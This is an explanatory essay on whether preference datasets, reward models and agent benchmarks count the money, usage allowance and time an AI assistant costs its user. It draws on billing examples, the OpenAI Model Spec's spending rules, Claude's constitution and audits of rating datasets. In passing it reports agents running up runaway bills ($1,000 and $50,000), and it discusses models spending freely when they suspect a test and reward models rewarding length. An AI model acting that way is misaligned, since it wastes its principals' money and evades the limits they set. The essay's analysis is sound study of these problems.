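# Whether preference data, reward models and agent benchmarks count what an assistant costs its user

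## How an assistant spends its user's money, and how it is trained to be helpful

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that answers questions and carries out tasks for a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The principal may be, for example, the user who types a request or the company that deploys the assistant in a product. Many assistants now also work as agents, which means that the model runs in a loop. It makes a tool call (a request to something outside the model, such as a search engine, a program or a paid service), reads the result, chooses the next step, and repeats this until it stops. All of this takes money and time, much of it the principal's.

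In August 2026 Branden Jenkins, the chief executive of the software company Maxio, found that a weekend of coding with an AI agent had cost $1,000. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, Jenkins had set up a prepaid wallet that bought another $1,000 of credit whenever it ran out, charging his card without asking again, and he couldn't get a refund. Maxio's staff have spending limits and must request approval to exceed them, but Jenkins had no limit. He blamed much of the waste on the agent's mistakes and some on his own habit of telling the agent he liked what it offered and wanted more, then realizing much later that he didn't want the result.

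A thousand dollars is a small sum for a company on its way to $100 million in yearly revenue, as Jenkins said. The order of events matters more than the sum, because he approved the agent's work piece by piece, judging only what it had just produced, and saw the total price afterwards. Training can also separate approval from cost, when one person approves an answer and someone else pays for it.

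### What gets spent

Most of the bill is for tokens, the small units of text (a short word, or a piece of a longer one) that models read and write. Providers charge more per token for output, which is everything the model writes, than for input, which is everything it reads. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the same prices for Claude Fable 5.2.

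Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. Customers can't see this text but pay for it at the output price, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*. It can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. In the guide's sample usage record, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, which leaves 162 for the answer. If a request reaches its length limit while the model is still reasoning, the customer can pay without getting an answer. A user or a product can partly control this with an effort setting, which adjusts how much the model thinks and does before it answers.

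Tool calls cost extra. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge $10 per 1,000 web searches, plus the tokens needed to read the results. OpenAI also rents out containers, the isolated computers in which an agent runs programs, for between 3 cents and $1.92 per 20 minutes. Anthropic charges 8 cents an hour for a running session of an agent that it hosts. At a cent per search, the total is usually small, but an agent can make a great many calls before anyone checks. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. An accounting agent at a financial company met a corrupted record, repeatedly tried to repair it, and ran up a bill of about $50,000 in under an hour, with no attacker involved.

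Agents also buy things. Gutierrez (2026), in *AI Agents Are Spending. Are CFOs in Control?*, a brief from the consultancy Bain, warns that agents make spending decisions in real time and that financial controls are lagging behind. Purchases need separate treatment from tokens because the purchase may be what the user asked for. A user who tells an agent to book a $400 flight gets the flight for that money, but still loses something if a $300 flight would have done just as well, or if the agent spent $30 on tokens finding it.

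Users also spend time waiting, and price lists give a rough idea of what that time is worth to them. Anthropic charges double for a fast mode that produces output up to 2.5 times as quickly, and half price for batches of work that can wait. OpenAI discounts background requests by 30% if they may take up to two hours and by 40% if they may take up to eight. These prices apply only to the machine's delay, and no provider's list includes a price for the time a person spends checking what the agent did.

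### Who pays

Under metered billing, the customer pays for each token and each paid tool call, so a wasteful run costs more than a frugal one.

Under a subscription, the same waste uses up an allowance. Anthropic describes its usage limits as a "conversation budget". Most paid plans have one limit that resets every five hours and another that resets every week. Long conversations, tools, more demanding models and higher effort settings use them up faster. A subscriber whose assistant rambles pays nothing extra but may reach a limit sooner and have to wait for it to reset. Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* explains how subscribers can keep working past their limits by paying the standard per-token prices. They can set a monthly cap or choose "unlimited", and can have their balance topped up automatically.

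When an employer pays for an assistant, the person who instructs it doesn't get the bill. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) followed 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains for five weeks. They point out that the employer usually sees only how many tokens were used, not what they were used for. In a week when an engineer spent twice their usual amount, they made only about 10% more commits (saved changes to the code). Some of the remaining spending surely went on planning, research and other work that never becomes a commit, so the figure doesn't prove waste, but the employer can't tell from the bill whether there was any. Some employers even want engineers to spend more. Agarwal and colleagues mention that Salesforce has set minimum monthly spending targets for its engineers, and that an employee at Meta built a dashboard on which colleagues competed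 to use the most tokens. In those settings, an assistant that saved the employer money might not have made its user any happier.

In the last arrangement, a company puts the assistant in its own product, and the assistant has two principals, the company and its customer. For example, a shop that puts a support assistant on its website pays for the tokens, while the shopper has to wait for the answer and read it.

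All four arrangements involve a user-borne cost, meaning the user's money, usage allowance or time that the assistant uses up. This includes the shop's token bill, because the shop is a customer of the model's provider. It excludes costs that only the provider pays. If a subscriber on a flat price stays within their limits, an extra thousand tokens uses some of the provider's electricity and computing time, and also a little of the subscriber's allowance and a few seconds of their time.

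A pricing change can shift the expense of a wasteful session from the provider to the user, even if the model stays the same. GitHub used to meter its coding assistant, Copilot, by the request, so a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the user the same. GitHub (2026) said that it had absorbed much of the growing expense and could not continue to do so. On 1 June 2026 it began charging most customers by the token, so they took on the expense of wasteful sessions, which had previously fallen mostly on GitHub.

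So anyone who checks whether an assistant counts its user's costs has to ask how the user is billed. A provider that charges by the token earns more from each additional token, while one that charges a flat price gains when its model writes less, whether or not the user does. A provider may therefore train its model to be brief to reduce its own costs, so brevity alone is not evidence that anyone counted the user's.

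### Why long runs grow expensive

A language model keeps no memory between one call and the next. To continue a piece of work, the software around it sends the whole record so far, and the model reads it all again. Kumar (2026), in *TurnCost*, writes this as

C_t = C_0 + Σ_{j<t} (o_j + r_j)

Here C_t is the number of tokens the model reads at turn t, C_0 is the number it starts with, and o_j and r_j are the numbers of tokens that the model wrote and its tool returned at an earlier turn j. The sum runs over every turn before t, so the customer pays for each token when it first arrives and again on every later turn.

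Take a made-up run of 40 turns, each adding 3,000 tokens, on a model that charges $5 per million tokens of input. The first turn reads 3,000 tokens, the second 6,000, the fortieth 120,000. Altogether that makes

3,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 3,000 × 820 = 2,460,000 tokens

and a charge of $12.30. Only 120,000 of those tokens were ever new. Reading each of them once would have cost 60 cents.

Providers reduce this cost by caching, which means storing the processed form of text the model has already read and charging less when the model reads it again. If every reading after the first costs a tenth of the normal price, the 120,000 new tokens still cost $0.60, the other 2,340,000 cost $1.17, and the total falls to about $1.77. This leaves out the output tokens and the fee for writing text into the cache, which Anthropic lists at 1.25 times the normal input price for text stored for five minutes.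 A tenth is Anthropic's rate for most of its models, and *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), a study of ways to compress agents' records, assumes the same. The discount is larger on the newest models, with cached text costing a twentieth of the normal price on Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Fable 5.2.

Caching lowers the cost of a run, but the cost still grows faster than the number of turns. Doubling the made-up run to 80 turns brings the input to 9.72 million tokens, which cost $48.60 without caching and $5.94 with it. Even with caching, that is more than three times the cost of the original run. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, prove that when each step in a chain depends on the one before, replaying the full history makes the input grow with the square of the number of steps, while sending each step only what it needs makes the input grow in proportion to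 the number of steps. A deeper caching discount delays the point at which re-reading costs more than first reading. In the made-up run, this happens after 21 turns if re-read tokens are charged at a tenth of the full price, and after 81 turns if they are charged at a fortieth.

Kumar simulated how a cache would have handled 600 published trajectories from coding agents (a trajectory is the full record of one agent run, including its reasoning, tool calls, results and final answer). The cache would have served 98.6% of the input tokens, and a calculation that ignored caching overstated the cost about sevenfold, as it does in the 40-turn example. The median run lasted between 60 and 134 turns, depending on the model and the software around it, so 40 turns is fairly short. The number of turns explained 84% of the variance in the logarithm of a run's cost, and the average size of the tool results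 explained 4%. The relationship between turns and cost is partly true by definition, since more turns mean more reading, and Kumar notes that nobody has yet shown how many turns an agent could drop without doing worse work.

Tool results in those runs were mostly small, with medians below 300 tokens, but a large one can still be expensive. Anthropic estimates that a 500-kilobyte research paper is about 125,000 tokens. If the agent in the example fetched such a paper on its first turn and kept it in context to the end, the paper would add $3.00 to the $1.77.

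At JetBrains, the median agent call sent about 400 times as many tokens to the model as it received back. If nearly all of the input is billed at a tenth of the normal input price, and the output at five times the normal input price, the input still costs eight times as much as the output, which is the part the user sees. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 software problems, four times each, and found the same pattern. In the one model whose costs they broke down, Claude Sonnet 4.5, re-reading cached text was the largest expense in every phase of the work.

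They also found that the cost of a run is hard to predict. When the same model attempted the same problem several times, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times the tokens of another. Asking the agent for an estimate first doesn't help much, because the models' forecasts were systematically too low and correlated with their actual usage at 0.39 at best. The user pays for the run whether or not it succeeds. These models are at least a generation old, and newer ones may forecast better, but under a fixed price per token the user would still bear the risk of an expensive or failed run.

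### How a model learns what counts as helpful

A language model first learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. It can then write a good answer, but is not especially likely to. Further training makes good answers more likely, and for that the developer needs a signal that separates better behaviour from worse.

One source of that signal is a preference dataset, a collection of judgements about which of two or more responses is better. Typically a rater reads a conversation and two possible replies, then marks a scale that might run from "A much better" to "B much better". Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on training from human feedback, explains that developers work this way because it is far easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. Training usually keeps only which reply the rater preferred, and that reply may be poor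 or even incorrect.

Developers of the best-known models hire most of their raters through specialist firms, and these raters are professionals, though some products also show ordinary users two replies and ask them to pick one. Hired raters do not pay for the answers they read. They can notice how long a reply takes, but this may lead them to favor slower replies, as Lambert notes that people can think a model less intelligent if it replies too fast.

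Nobody can ask a human about each of the millions of responses that a model produces in training. So the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to stand in for the raters by giving any response a score. The usual way to get from comparisons to scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A ≻ B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

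The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B, given the prompt x. On the right, r(x, A) and r(x, B) are the reward model's scores for A and B as answers to x. The logistic function σ turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1 (e is the constant 2.718…). If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is 73%, and if A scores two points higher, it is 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every response's score would not change it. To train the reward model, the developer adjusts it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

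The formula has no term for cost, but it doesn't exclude cost either. The score r can reflect anything that influenced the raters and that the reward model can read. If raters had marked down expensive answers and the record included the price, the reward model could learn to mark them down too. If the price is missing, the reward model has only indirect signs of it, such as the length of the text, and it may well have a length bias, a tendency to score a response by its length apart from its quality. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert complains that a reward model combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste into one number. He also objects to a habit in the field of treating costs, rewards and preferences as interchangeable. Costs are measurable, while preferences are unstable and depend on how someone asks the question. Nobody has to infer a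 run's token bill from thousands of votes, because the provider's log already records it.

The next step is reinforcement learning. The model produces responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the model slightly to make high-scoring responses more likely. This cycle repeats. For an agent, the score may apply to a whole trajectory. After enough rounds, the model behaves in whatever way the scores favoured, including ways the raters never had in mind.

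Some tasks need no human rater because a program can check the result, such as whether a sum is right or whether repaired software passes its tests. The developer can then use that result directly as the reward, say 1 for success and 0 for failure. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It avoids the quirks of human taste, but in its simplest form the reward does not account for expense. Two runs that pass the same tests both get a 1, even if one used 30 times as many tokens as the other.

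Developers and their customers then compare the finished systems on agent benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an environment to work in and a way to check the outcome. SWE-bench Verified, which Bai and colleagues used, consists of 500 real problems from public software projects, each with the project's code and tests. A system's headline score is the share of problems it solves. Benchmarks can influence how systems are built even when they aren't used in training, because developers work to raise the scores that buyers look at.

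Training and evaluation could account for the user's costs at several points. The people who write instructions for raters could ask them to weigh the cost, and raters could see it next to each answer. The reward model could take it as an input. The program that checks for success could lower the score for it, and the people who run a benchmark could publish dollars beside percentages. At which of these points could cost enter the signal, and at which does it enter now?

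## What the published rules for assistants say about spending

Judging whether a training signal treats cost properly requires knowing what the developer wanted the assistant to do about cost. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave, and both are relevant to spending.

A rule about spending can require an assistant to keep to an agreed limit, to avoid waste within that limit, and to ask when it isn't clear how the user would trade money against time or quality. An assistant can meet one of these requirements and fail another. If a user allows $50 for a job that should cost $5 and the assistant spends $49, it has kept to the limit but wasted $44. An assistant that stops every few minutes to ask whether it may spend another ten cents wastes little money but a lot of the user's time.

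### Keeping to a limit

The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* contained all three duties, and the one about limits was the strictest. Before a task with many steps, the assistant and the user had to share an understanding of its "scope of autonomy". The scope covered which sub-goals the assistant could pursue, when it had to pause for approval, and which side effects were acceptable, including the time and money it could spend. The assistant always had to keep to this scope, even if going beyond it seemed to be in the user's interest. If it couldn't finish the job within the scope, or if a wider scope would give much better results, it had to tell the user and get approval.

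OpenAI added the scope rule in September 2025, after it had released an agent that could act on the web. Its *Model Release Notes* compare the assistant to a consultant who works under a contract and acts only with the client's explicit or implicit agreement on "permitted actions, subgoals, and costs". Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* records that the first Model Spec, from May 2024, had a default of being "thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits". That default has more to do with the length of an answer than with the user's spending.

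OpenAI also proposed recording the agreement in a format called ScopeOfAutonomy. Its fields included allowed_tools, latest_time and max_cost, so that the platform running the assistant could check and enforce them. The max_cost field would act as a budget cap if the platform stopped the work at that amount. Every scope also needed a shutdown timer, after which the assistant had to stop until someone confirmed a new scope.

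The cap and the timer guard against different accidents. The accounting agent that ran up about $50,000 in under an hour would have spent it all before a one-hour timer went off, but a $100 cap would have stopped it almost at once. A timer is more useful against a cheap agent that keeps running for weeks after everyone has forgotten it. Sub-agents (agents that the assistant gives part of the work to) had to operate under the same scope. A platform that enforces this has to add up their spending, because ten sub-agents with separate $100 caps could spend $1,000.

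One of the Spec's examples shows how a user and an assistant might agree on a spending limit. The user asks the assistant to plan a business trip to London and book the flights and hotel through a saved travel account, but gives no budget. In the answer that OpenAI marks as compliant, the assistant repeats the plan before booking anything, adds "Total budget authority: $4000" and a 24-hour deadline, and asks for corrections.

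So the assistant proposes the limit. This saves the user from writing a contract, but a busy user may agree to whatever number appears, and the assistant can easily stay within a generous one. The $4,000 is also evidently meant for flights, the hotel and transfers. Neither the example nor the list of fields makes clear whether it also covers the tokens used to search for them. This hardly matters for a business trip, but tokens may be the whole expense of a long piece of research, and a max_cost that covered only purchases would then not limit what the user spends.

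### Avoiding waste inside the limit

Within the scope, the assistant had to minimise side effects and keep each action proportionate to the objective. OpenAI's examples of side effects included direct expenditures, such as buying tickets, and delegating work to a sub-agent. The list ended with "Even simply generating tokens may technically consume the user's time and money". These examples cover purchases, tokens and waiting, which make up most of the burden on the user.

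The word "technically" suggests that OpenAI saw tokens as a marginal case. The rest of the guidance supports this reading, since it is mostly about damage that is hard to undo, such as deleted files. It recommends backups, trial runs and a record of what the assistant did, all of which use more tokens. An assistant that skipped a backup to save 20 cents would be following the item about tokens but ignoring the purpose of the section, so "minimise side effects" can't simply mean "spend as little as possible".

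OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the guidance on side effects as a set of considerations to balance against other objectives, "like completing the task quickly and effectively". Suppose the assistant in the London example spends $3,900 when a $2,900 itinerary would have been just as good. It has stayed within the limit but wasted $1,000. But if the more expensive itinerary has a non-stop flight and the cheaper one has a seven-hour layover, two reasonable raters could read the same rule and disagree about whether any money was wasted. Deciding whether the spending was proportionate requires a cost weight, a number for how much quality a dollar should buy, and the rule doesn't supply one.

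### Asking when the trade-off is unclear

OpenAI acknowledged this gap in 2025. The assistant was supposed to clarify, when practical, any unclear preference about how to trade off side effects, cost, speed and quality, as part of agreeing on the scope. If doubt remained, it was supposed to make reasonable assumptions acceptable in any plausible case and avoid significant risks the user hadn't approved. In the London example, the assistant says it will assume non-stop flights, and the user can correct this in the same reply that approves the budget.

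Questions also take up the user's time, and OpenAI warned against asking too many. If the assistant's scope is so narrow that users have to confirm trivial actions, they may start confirming everything out of habit. The chief executive whose weekend of coding cost $1,000 was already approving the work piece by piece, so more requests for approval would probably not have helped him, but a single question about the total might have.

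### Earning money for the provider

A separate rule in OpenAI's 2025 Spec barred the assistant from aiming to raise revenue or sell upgrades for OpenAI or any other provider of language models, or to accumulate computing power or other resources for itself. In the rule's example, a user on the free plan is curious about upgrading but mentions that money is tight and that they mostly need quick coding hints and help with emails. The answer that breaks the rule begins "You should definitely upgrade!", while the compliant one compares the plans and points out that the free plan may still meet the user's needs.

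This rule protects users from an assistant that tries to make them spend, but not from one that is merely wasteful. If a model writes long answers because raters liked them, a provider that bills by the token earns more, even though the model has not pursued revenue. OpenAI also describes the rule as a commitment about its own intention to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. A company could honour that commitment and still train on a signal that leaves out cost because nobody thought to include it.

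The rule also doesn't extend to the businesses that build on OpenAI's models. In another of the Spec's examples, a shop has told its assistant to steer customers towards its own products. When a customer asks for a competitor's product, the compliant answer offers similar products from the shop. An assistant like this takes instructions from both a business and its customer, and the business may want the customer to spend more.

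### The revision of October 2026

OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since, most recently on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models that take more consequential actions need to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version is built around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and acting with care. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects the company's announcements, lists the guidance on side effects among the parts OpenAI revised.

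Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new texts similar in philosophy and practice, with one change that bears on spending. The section on controlling side effects used to be a "root" rule, which nobody could override in a conversation, and is now a "user-level" principle, which a user can explicitly override. Mowshowitz was sorry to see this, but passed on an AI model's assessment that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do. That is plausible when the user is the one paying, since a user could always approve a generous budget.

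The rules are less clear when a company has put the assistant in its own product. Under the 2025 rules, developers could override user-level principles too, and users may not see the developers' instructions. If that still holds, a company that resells tokens at a markup could instruct the assistant not to conserve them, and its customers would pay without knowing why.

Mowshowitz also quotes a rule that remains at root level. The model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise. Under this rule, a test with play money is a fair way to check how an assistant spends, and a model that spends freely because it suspects the money isn't real is breaking the rule.

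### Where thrift fits in Claude's constitution

By contrast, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate good values and judgment in its model, Claude, over giving it strict rules. It concedes that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify. For example, anyone with the log can check whether an agent exceeded max_cost, but they would need their own judgment to assess whether it spent money sensibly.

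The constitution names five things that Claude has to pay attention to in order to be helpful:

- immediate desires, the specific outcome that the principal is asking for, taken neither too literally nor too liberally
- final goals, the deeper objective behind the request
- background desiderata, the unstated standards that a response should meet
- autonomy, the principal's right to make their own decisions
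- wellbeing, the user's long-term flourishing

None of the published rules refers explicitly to money. But if a user sets a budget, that budget is part of the request, and how they spend within their means is surely their decision. The rules are harder to apply when the user hasn't mentioned cost.

A user's wish to limit spending fits naturally under background desiderata, which Askell and colleagues define as implicit standards and preferences that a user might not mention even when asked about their final goals. Their example is a programmer who wants Claude to keep using the same programming language. Similarly, someone asked about the goal of a coding project would say that the program should work, and wouldn't think to add that fixing it shouldn't cost $300.

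Thrift fits the description of a background standard imperfectly, for two reasons. First, these are standards that "a response should conform to", and a response shows a change of programming language but not what it cost to produce. Two runs can end in identical code at very different prices, so thrift is a background standard only if "response" includes everything the agent did along the way. Second, a program is either in the right language or it isn't, while cost is a matter of degree, and spending more often buys something useful. Some users would gladly pay double for a more careful check, and at companies that set their engineers minimum spending targets, the unstated preference may even be to spend more.

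Another of the five, final goals, unintentionally encourages thrift. To illustrate it, Askell and colleagues write that Claude should point out other bugs it notices while fixing the one it was asked to fix, but should not necessarily fix them. The example concerns what the user wants, but the same restraint also saves the user from paying for repairs they didn't request. The constitution also gives Claude some reason to spend more, because it treats being too cautious or unhelpful as a real risk, "never trivially 'safe'", and an agent can always find one more thing to check.

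The five considerations don't state a duty to avoid waste. A rater can infer one from them, but raters might disagree about how much waste it allows. The constitution also addresses the user's time in its separate guidance on long autonomous tasks, including the time lost waiting for a human and work that continues unnoticed.

### Why a rule is not a reward

A published rule is evidence of what a developer intends. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 Spec that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Cornelißen (2026) quotes the same admission in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, an article about the October 2026 version. Askell and colleagues also warn that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution's ideals.

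OpenAI gives four reasons why its models may not follow its published rules, and all of them could apply to spending. Training may lag behind the rules, which OpenAI usually writes to be up to three months ahead of the models. Training can also accidentally teach the opposite of a rule, as a reward model biased toward long answers would if the rule were to save tokens. No training covers every situation users will come up with. Finally, a model may do the right thing in training for the wrong reason. If it learned to write short answers when the point was to save the user money, it could still make hundreds of needless tool calls before each one.

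A rule changes a model only if it changes the scores the model receives in training. Raters, reward models and test programs that are given only the finished code can't score a run higher for costing less, however good the developer's published rule about proportionate spending is.

Anthropic's constitution is more directly connected to training. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses it to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses. But a person or model ranking two responses by the constitution can count their cost only if the cost is visible and the ranker takes the constitution's list to include thrift, which it doesn't mention.

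A developer can also save its users time without writing a rule. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the default thinking time of one of its reasoning models because, according to its release notes, it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It attributes such changes to continuing experiments on the balance between quality and speed. OpenAI took users' time into account by changing a setting, which doesn't show that the model had learned to weigh that time against quality.

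On the day OpenAI published its latest Spec, it also made GPT-6 more concise in ChatGPT. According to Releasebot's copy of the announcement, the change applied to Free and Go users and people who weren't signed in. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the main model unchanged and would get the concise one only after reaching their limits. Shorter answers on a free plan save OpenAI money and the user time, so either could have been the reason.

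## Checking whether a preference dataset records cost

Anyone who has a preference dataset and the instructions its raters followed can check whether its comparisons could have taught a model thrift. There are four questions to ask, in this order:

1. What did the raters see? A price or a token count can affect a judgement only if it was on the screen.
2. What did the instructions ask them to judge? Raters who can see a price may have orders to ignore it.
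3. Did the compared responses differ in cost? If both cost the same, the choice between them reveals nothing about cost.
4. Did the raters pay or wait? People who spend their own money or time have a reason to care that hired raters lack.

It also helps to know which comparisons the developer discarded after collecting them, especially ties, which developers usually drop. When two answers are equally good, the user is better off with the one that costs less, so cost ought to decide ties.

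### Datasets of written answers

For InstructGPT, in 2022, OpenAI hired people to rank several answers to the same prompt. For Anthropic's helpful–harmless data, from the same year, crowd workers chose between two replies. Neither group saw a price or paid for what they read. Anthropic released its data as pairs of texts, one chosen and one rejected, so a reward model trained on them has only the text as input. UltraFeedback, from 2023, used GPT-4 to rate answers, so no rater paid or waited for an answer.

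NVIDIA's HelpSteer series looks more promising, because its raters score verbosity. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the third version, which has over 40,000 comparisons by more than 6,400 raters, and includes the full rating instructions. Raters score each response on correctness, clarity, complexity of language, verbosity and overall helpfulness. The verbosity scale runs from 1, for an answer that is as concise as it can be, to 5, for one that is particularly long given what the prompt asked, whether the length comes from repetition or insight.

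The raters then say which response they prefer. According to the instructions, verbosity should in most cases have no direct effect on this ranking. Padding already counts against an answer under clarity, and missing information counts against it under correctness. Length itself matters only when the responses are otherwise equal, and raters then "should slightly prefer the shorter one".

That tie-break slightly favours brevity. It affects reward-model training when every rater considers a pair a tie but leans towards the shorter response. When the raters lean in different directions and their average rounds to zero, Wang and colleagues exclude the pair from training.

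Raters noticed length more than this suggests. About 31% of their written justifications, and 38% of those for coding tasks, contain a word related to length. But the list of words includes "detailed", "thorough" and "comprehensive", so some of those raters were probably praising an answer for being long.

Raters had to skip some prompts, including any that required internet access or files on a computer and any that called for more than 2,000 words. These exclusions are reasonable for a dataset of chat answers, but they remove nearly all the tasks that make an agent expensive to use.

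### Why length on the page is a poor proxy

Even a strict penalty for long answers would reflect cost poorly, because the price of a token depends on the model that wrote it. The 17 models behind HelpSteer3 include one with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 340 billion. Bigger models generally cost more to run, so two 300-word answers can have very different prices.

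Hidden reasoning can make a shorter answer cost more than a longer one. In the sample usage record from OpenAI's developer guide, the customer pays for 1,186 output tokens and sees 162. If the same model had answered in 400 tokens without reasoning, the visible answer would have been more than twice as long and cost about a third as much. A rater who marked it down for length would have favored the more expensive answer.

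The link between verbosity and cost is even weaker for agents, because most of the tokens are ones the model reads. An agent's run can cost $50 and end with a two-line message. Verbosity scores do reflect the time it takes a user to read the answer, which raters experience too, but the answer accounts for only a small part of what an agent spends.

### Votes from people with their own questions

Arenas are websites where a visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The voters are real users who wait for the answers, so arenas are a better place to look for user-borne cost. The best known is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports about 240,000 votes by January 2024, each stored with the two conversations it compares. The site collected more votes on pairs of models that performed similarly, because close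 contests take more votes to settle. Models that perform similarly can differ a lot in price, so many of those pairs would have been good tests of how voters weigh price if the site had shown it to them.

The French government's arena, compar:IA, comes closer. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that it had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, and that its published data include an estimate of the electricity each answer used. Visitors see that estimate and the models' names only after voting, so the estimate could not have affected their votes. An auditor who read only the column headings might mistakenly conclude that the dataset accounts for cost. Visitors also pay nothing for the answers, which the platform buys by the token.

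For coding, *Copilot Arena* (2025) describes an extension that shows programmers two suggested completions inside their editor. It gathered 11,604 votes from 1,642 users, and it chose which models to pair partly to keep delays short. This removes some of the variation in waiting time needed to check whether votes reflect it. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), which reuses these votes, keeps only those for the second suggestion on the screen, because people may accept the first without looking at the other. Programmers apparently do this to save time.

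The most relevant recent dataset covers websites built by agents. For *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,858 pairs of sites from Arena's users in July 2026. The users tried both sites, typically for about three minutes, and voted for the one they preferred. Each entry contains the prompt, the two finished sites, the vote and the records of both agents' work. Someone could use those records to estimate the resources each agent used, but the users were judging the sites. According to LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here*, the qualities that count in this arena are functionality, usability and fidelity to the request.

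Chi and colleagues also removed ties and any pair in which a site failed to build. If an agent spends $20 on a site that fails to build, the user pays for it, but the dataset excludes that attempt. Any cost estimate from these records would leave out some of the worst waste.

Arena also ranks agents by signals it extracts from their records, such as how quickly an agent recovers from a failed command. Arena says it can calculate what the work cost, but that this is "not a leaderboard signal". It updated the leaderboard on 18 November 2026, so the signals may have changed.

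| Dataset | What the judges saw | What they judged | Did the responses differ in cost? | Did the judges pay or wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT; Anthropic's helpful–harmless data | Text | Which answer was better | Probably little, since each was a single text reply | No, they did it as paid work |
| UltraFeedback | Text | Quality, scored by GPT-4 | Yes, several models wrote them | No, the judge was a model |
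| HelpSteer 1 to 3 | Text | Helpfulness first; in HelpSteer3, brevity only as a tie-break | In HelpSteer3 yes, the models included one of 2 billion parameters and one of 340 billion | No, they did it as paid work |
| LMArena votes | Two anonymous answers | Which answer they preferred | Yes, more than 50 models by 2024 | Waited, paid nothing |
| compar:IA | Two anonymous answers, with energy use after the vote | Which answer they preferred | Yes, including large models against small ones | Waited, paid nothing |
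| Copilot Arena | Two code completions | Which one to accept | Yes, ten models | Waited, though the site kept delays short |
| Arena's website pairs | Two finished sites | Which site they preferred | Yes, and the agents' records allow an estimate | Waited, paid nothing |

### What votes can teach about a cost nobody saw

None of these judges saw a price before choosing, and that puts a firm limit on what a reward model can learn from them. Let V stand for everything a rater sees about responses A and B, and C for what the two responses cost. If the rater has no other source of information, then

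P(A ≻ B | V, C) = P(A ≻ B | V)

In words, once someone knows what the rater saw on the screen, knowing the costs does not help them predict the vote. Cost and votes can still be correlated, because answers that cost more may be longer, tidier or more accurate, and raters may like them for it. That correlation comes entirely from the visible features, and it can be positive or negative.

If more expensive models write better answers, people will tend to vote for them. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite correlation in *PRISM-X*, which compared models fine-tuned on people's earlier ratings with a model given a description of the user in its prompt. The prompted model used 38 times as many tokens per answer, and the 530 participants liked it less. They had no way of counting the tokens, so they weren't objecting to the token use.

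Now suppose that 60% of raters prefer the dearer of two answers. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the two scores has to satisfy σ(gap) = 0.6, so

gap = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

Suppose six people in ten prefer the more expensive of two answers, and the cheaper one cost 10 cents. The reward gap is 0.41 whether the more expensive answer cost 20 cents or $1.50, so training pushes the model towards it equally hard in both cases. Yet plenty of users would pay another 10 cents for an answer that six in ten prefer, and far fewer would pay another $1.40. Collecting more votes would only make the estimate of the gap more precise.

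The argument fails if raters can guess the cost, for instance from a long wait or a panel of visible reasoning. An auditor should look for such clues and include them in V. People seem to be poor at this kind of guess, though. In *From Perception to Action*, Patkar, Rani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 77 people and found that 95% reported some awareness of AI's energy use, but 88% misjudged how much a chatbot uses.

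### What happens when voters wait

Waiting is the one cost that arena voters bear themselves, so if their votes reflect any cost, they should reflect this one. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested this using an accidental experiment at compar:IA.

In March 2026 the platform began storing answers to save money. When a visitor typed a prompt that a model had recently answered, the platform randomly either replayed a stored answer or requested a fresh one, which appeared as the model wrote it. The developers meant replays to look like live writing, but a server fault cut the pauses short. The median replay took 0.3 seconds to arrive, compared with 4.3 seconds for a fresh answer.

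For the same prompt, replaying an answer lowered its chance of winning a decisive vote (one that isn't a tie) by 25.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.4. Chen and colleagues also found 265 texts that had received decisive votes in both forms. These texts won 57% of those votes when streamed fresh and 29% when replayed. Voters were 23 points less likely to call the replayed text complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect.

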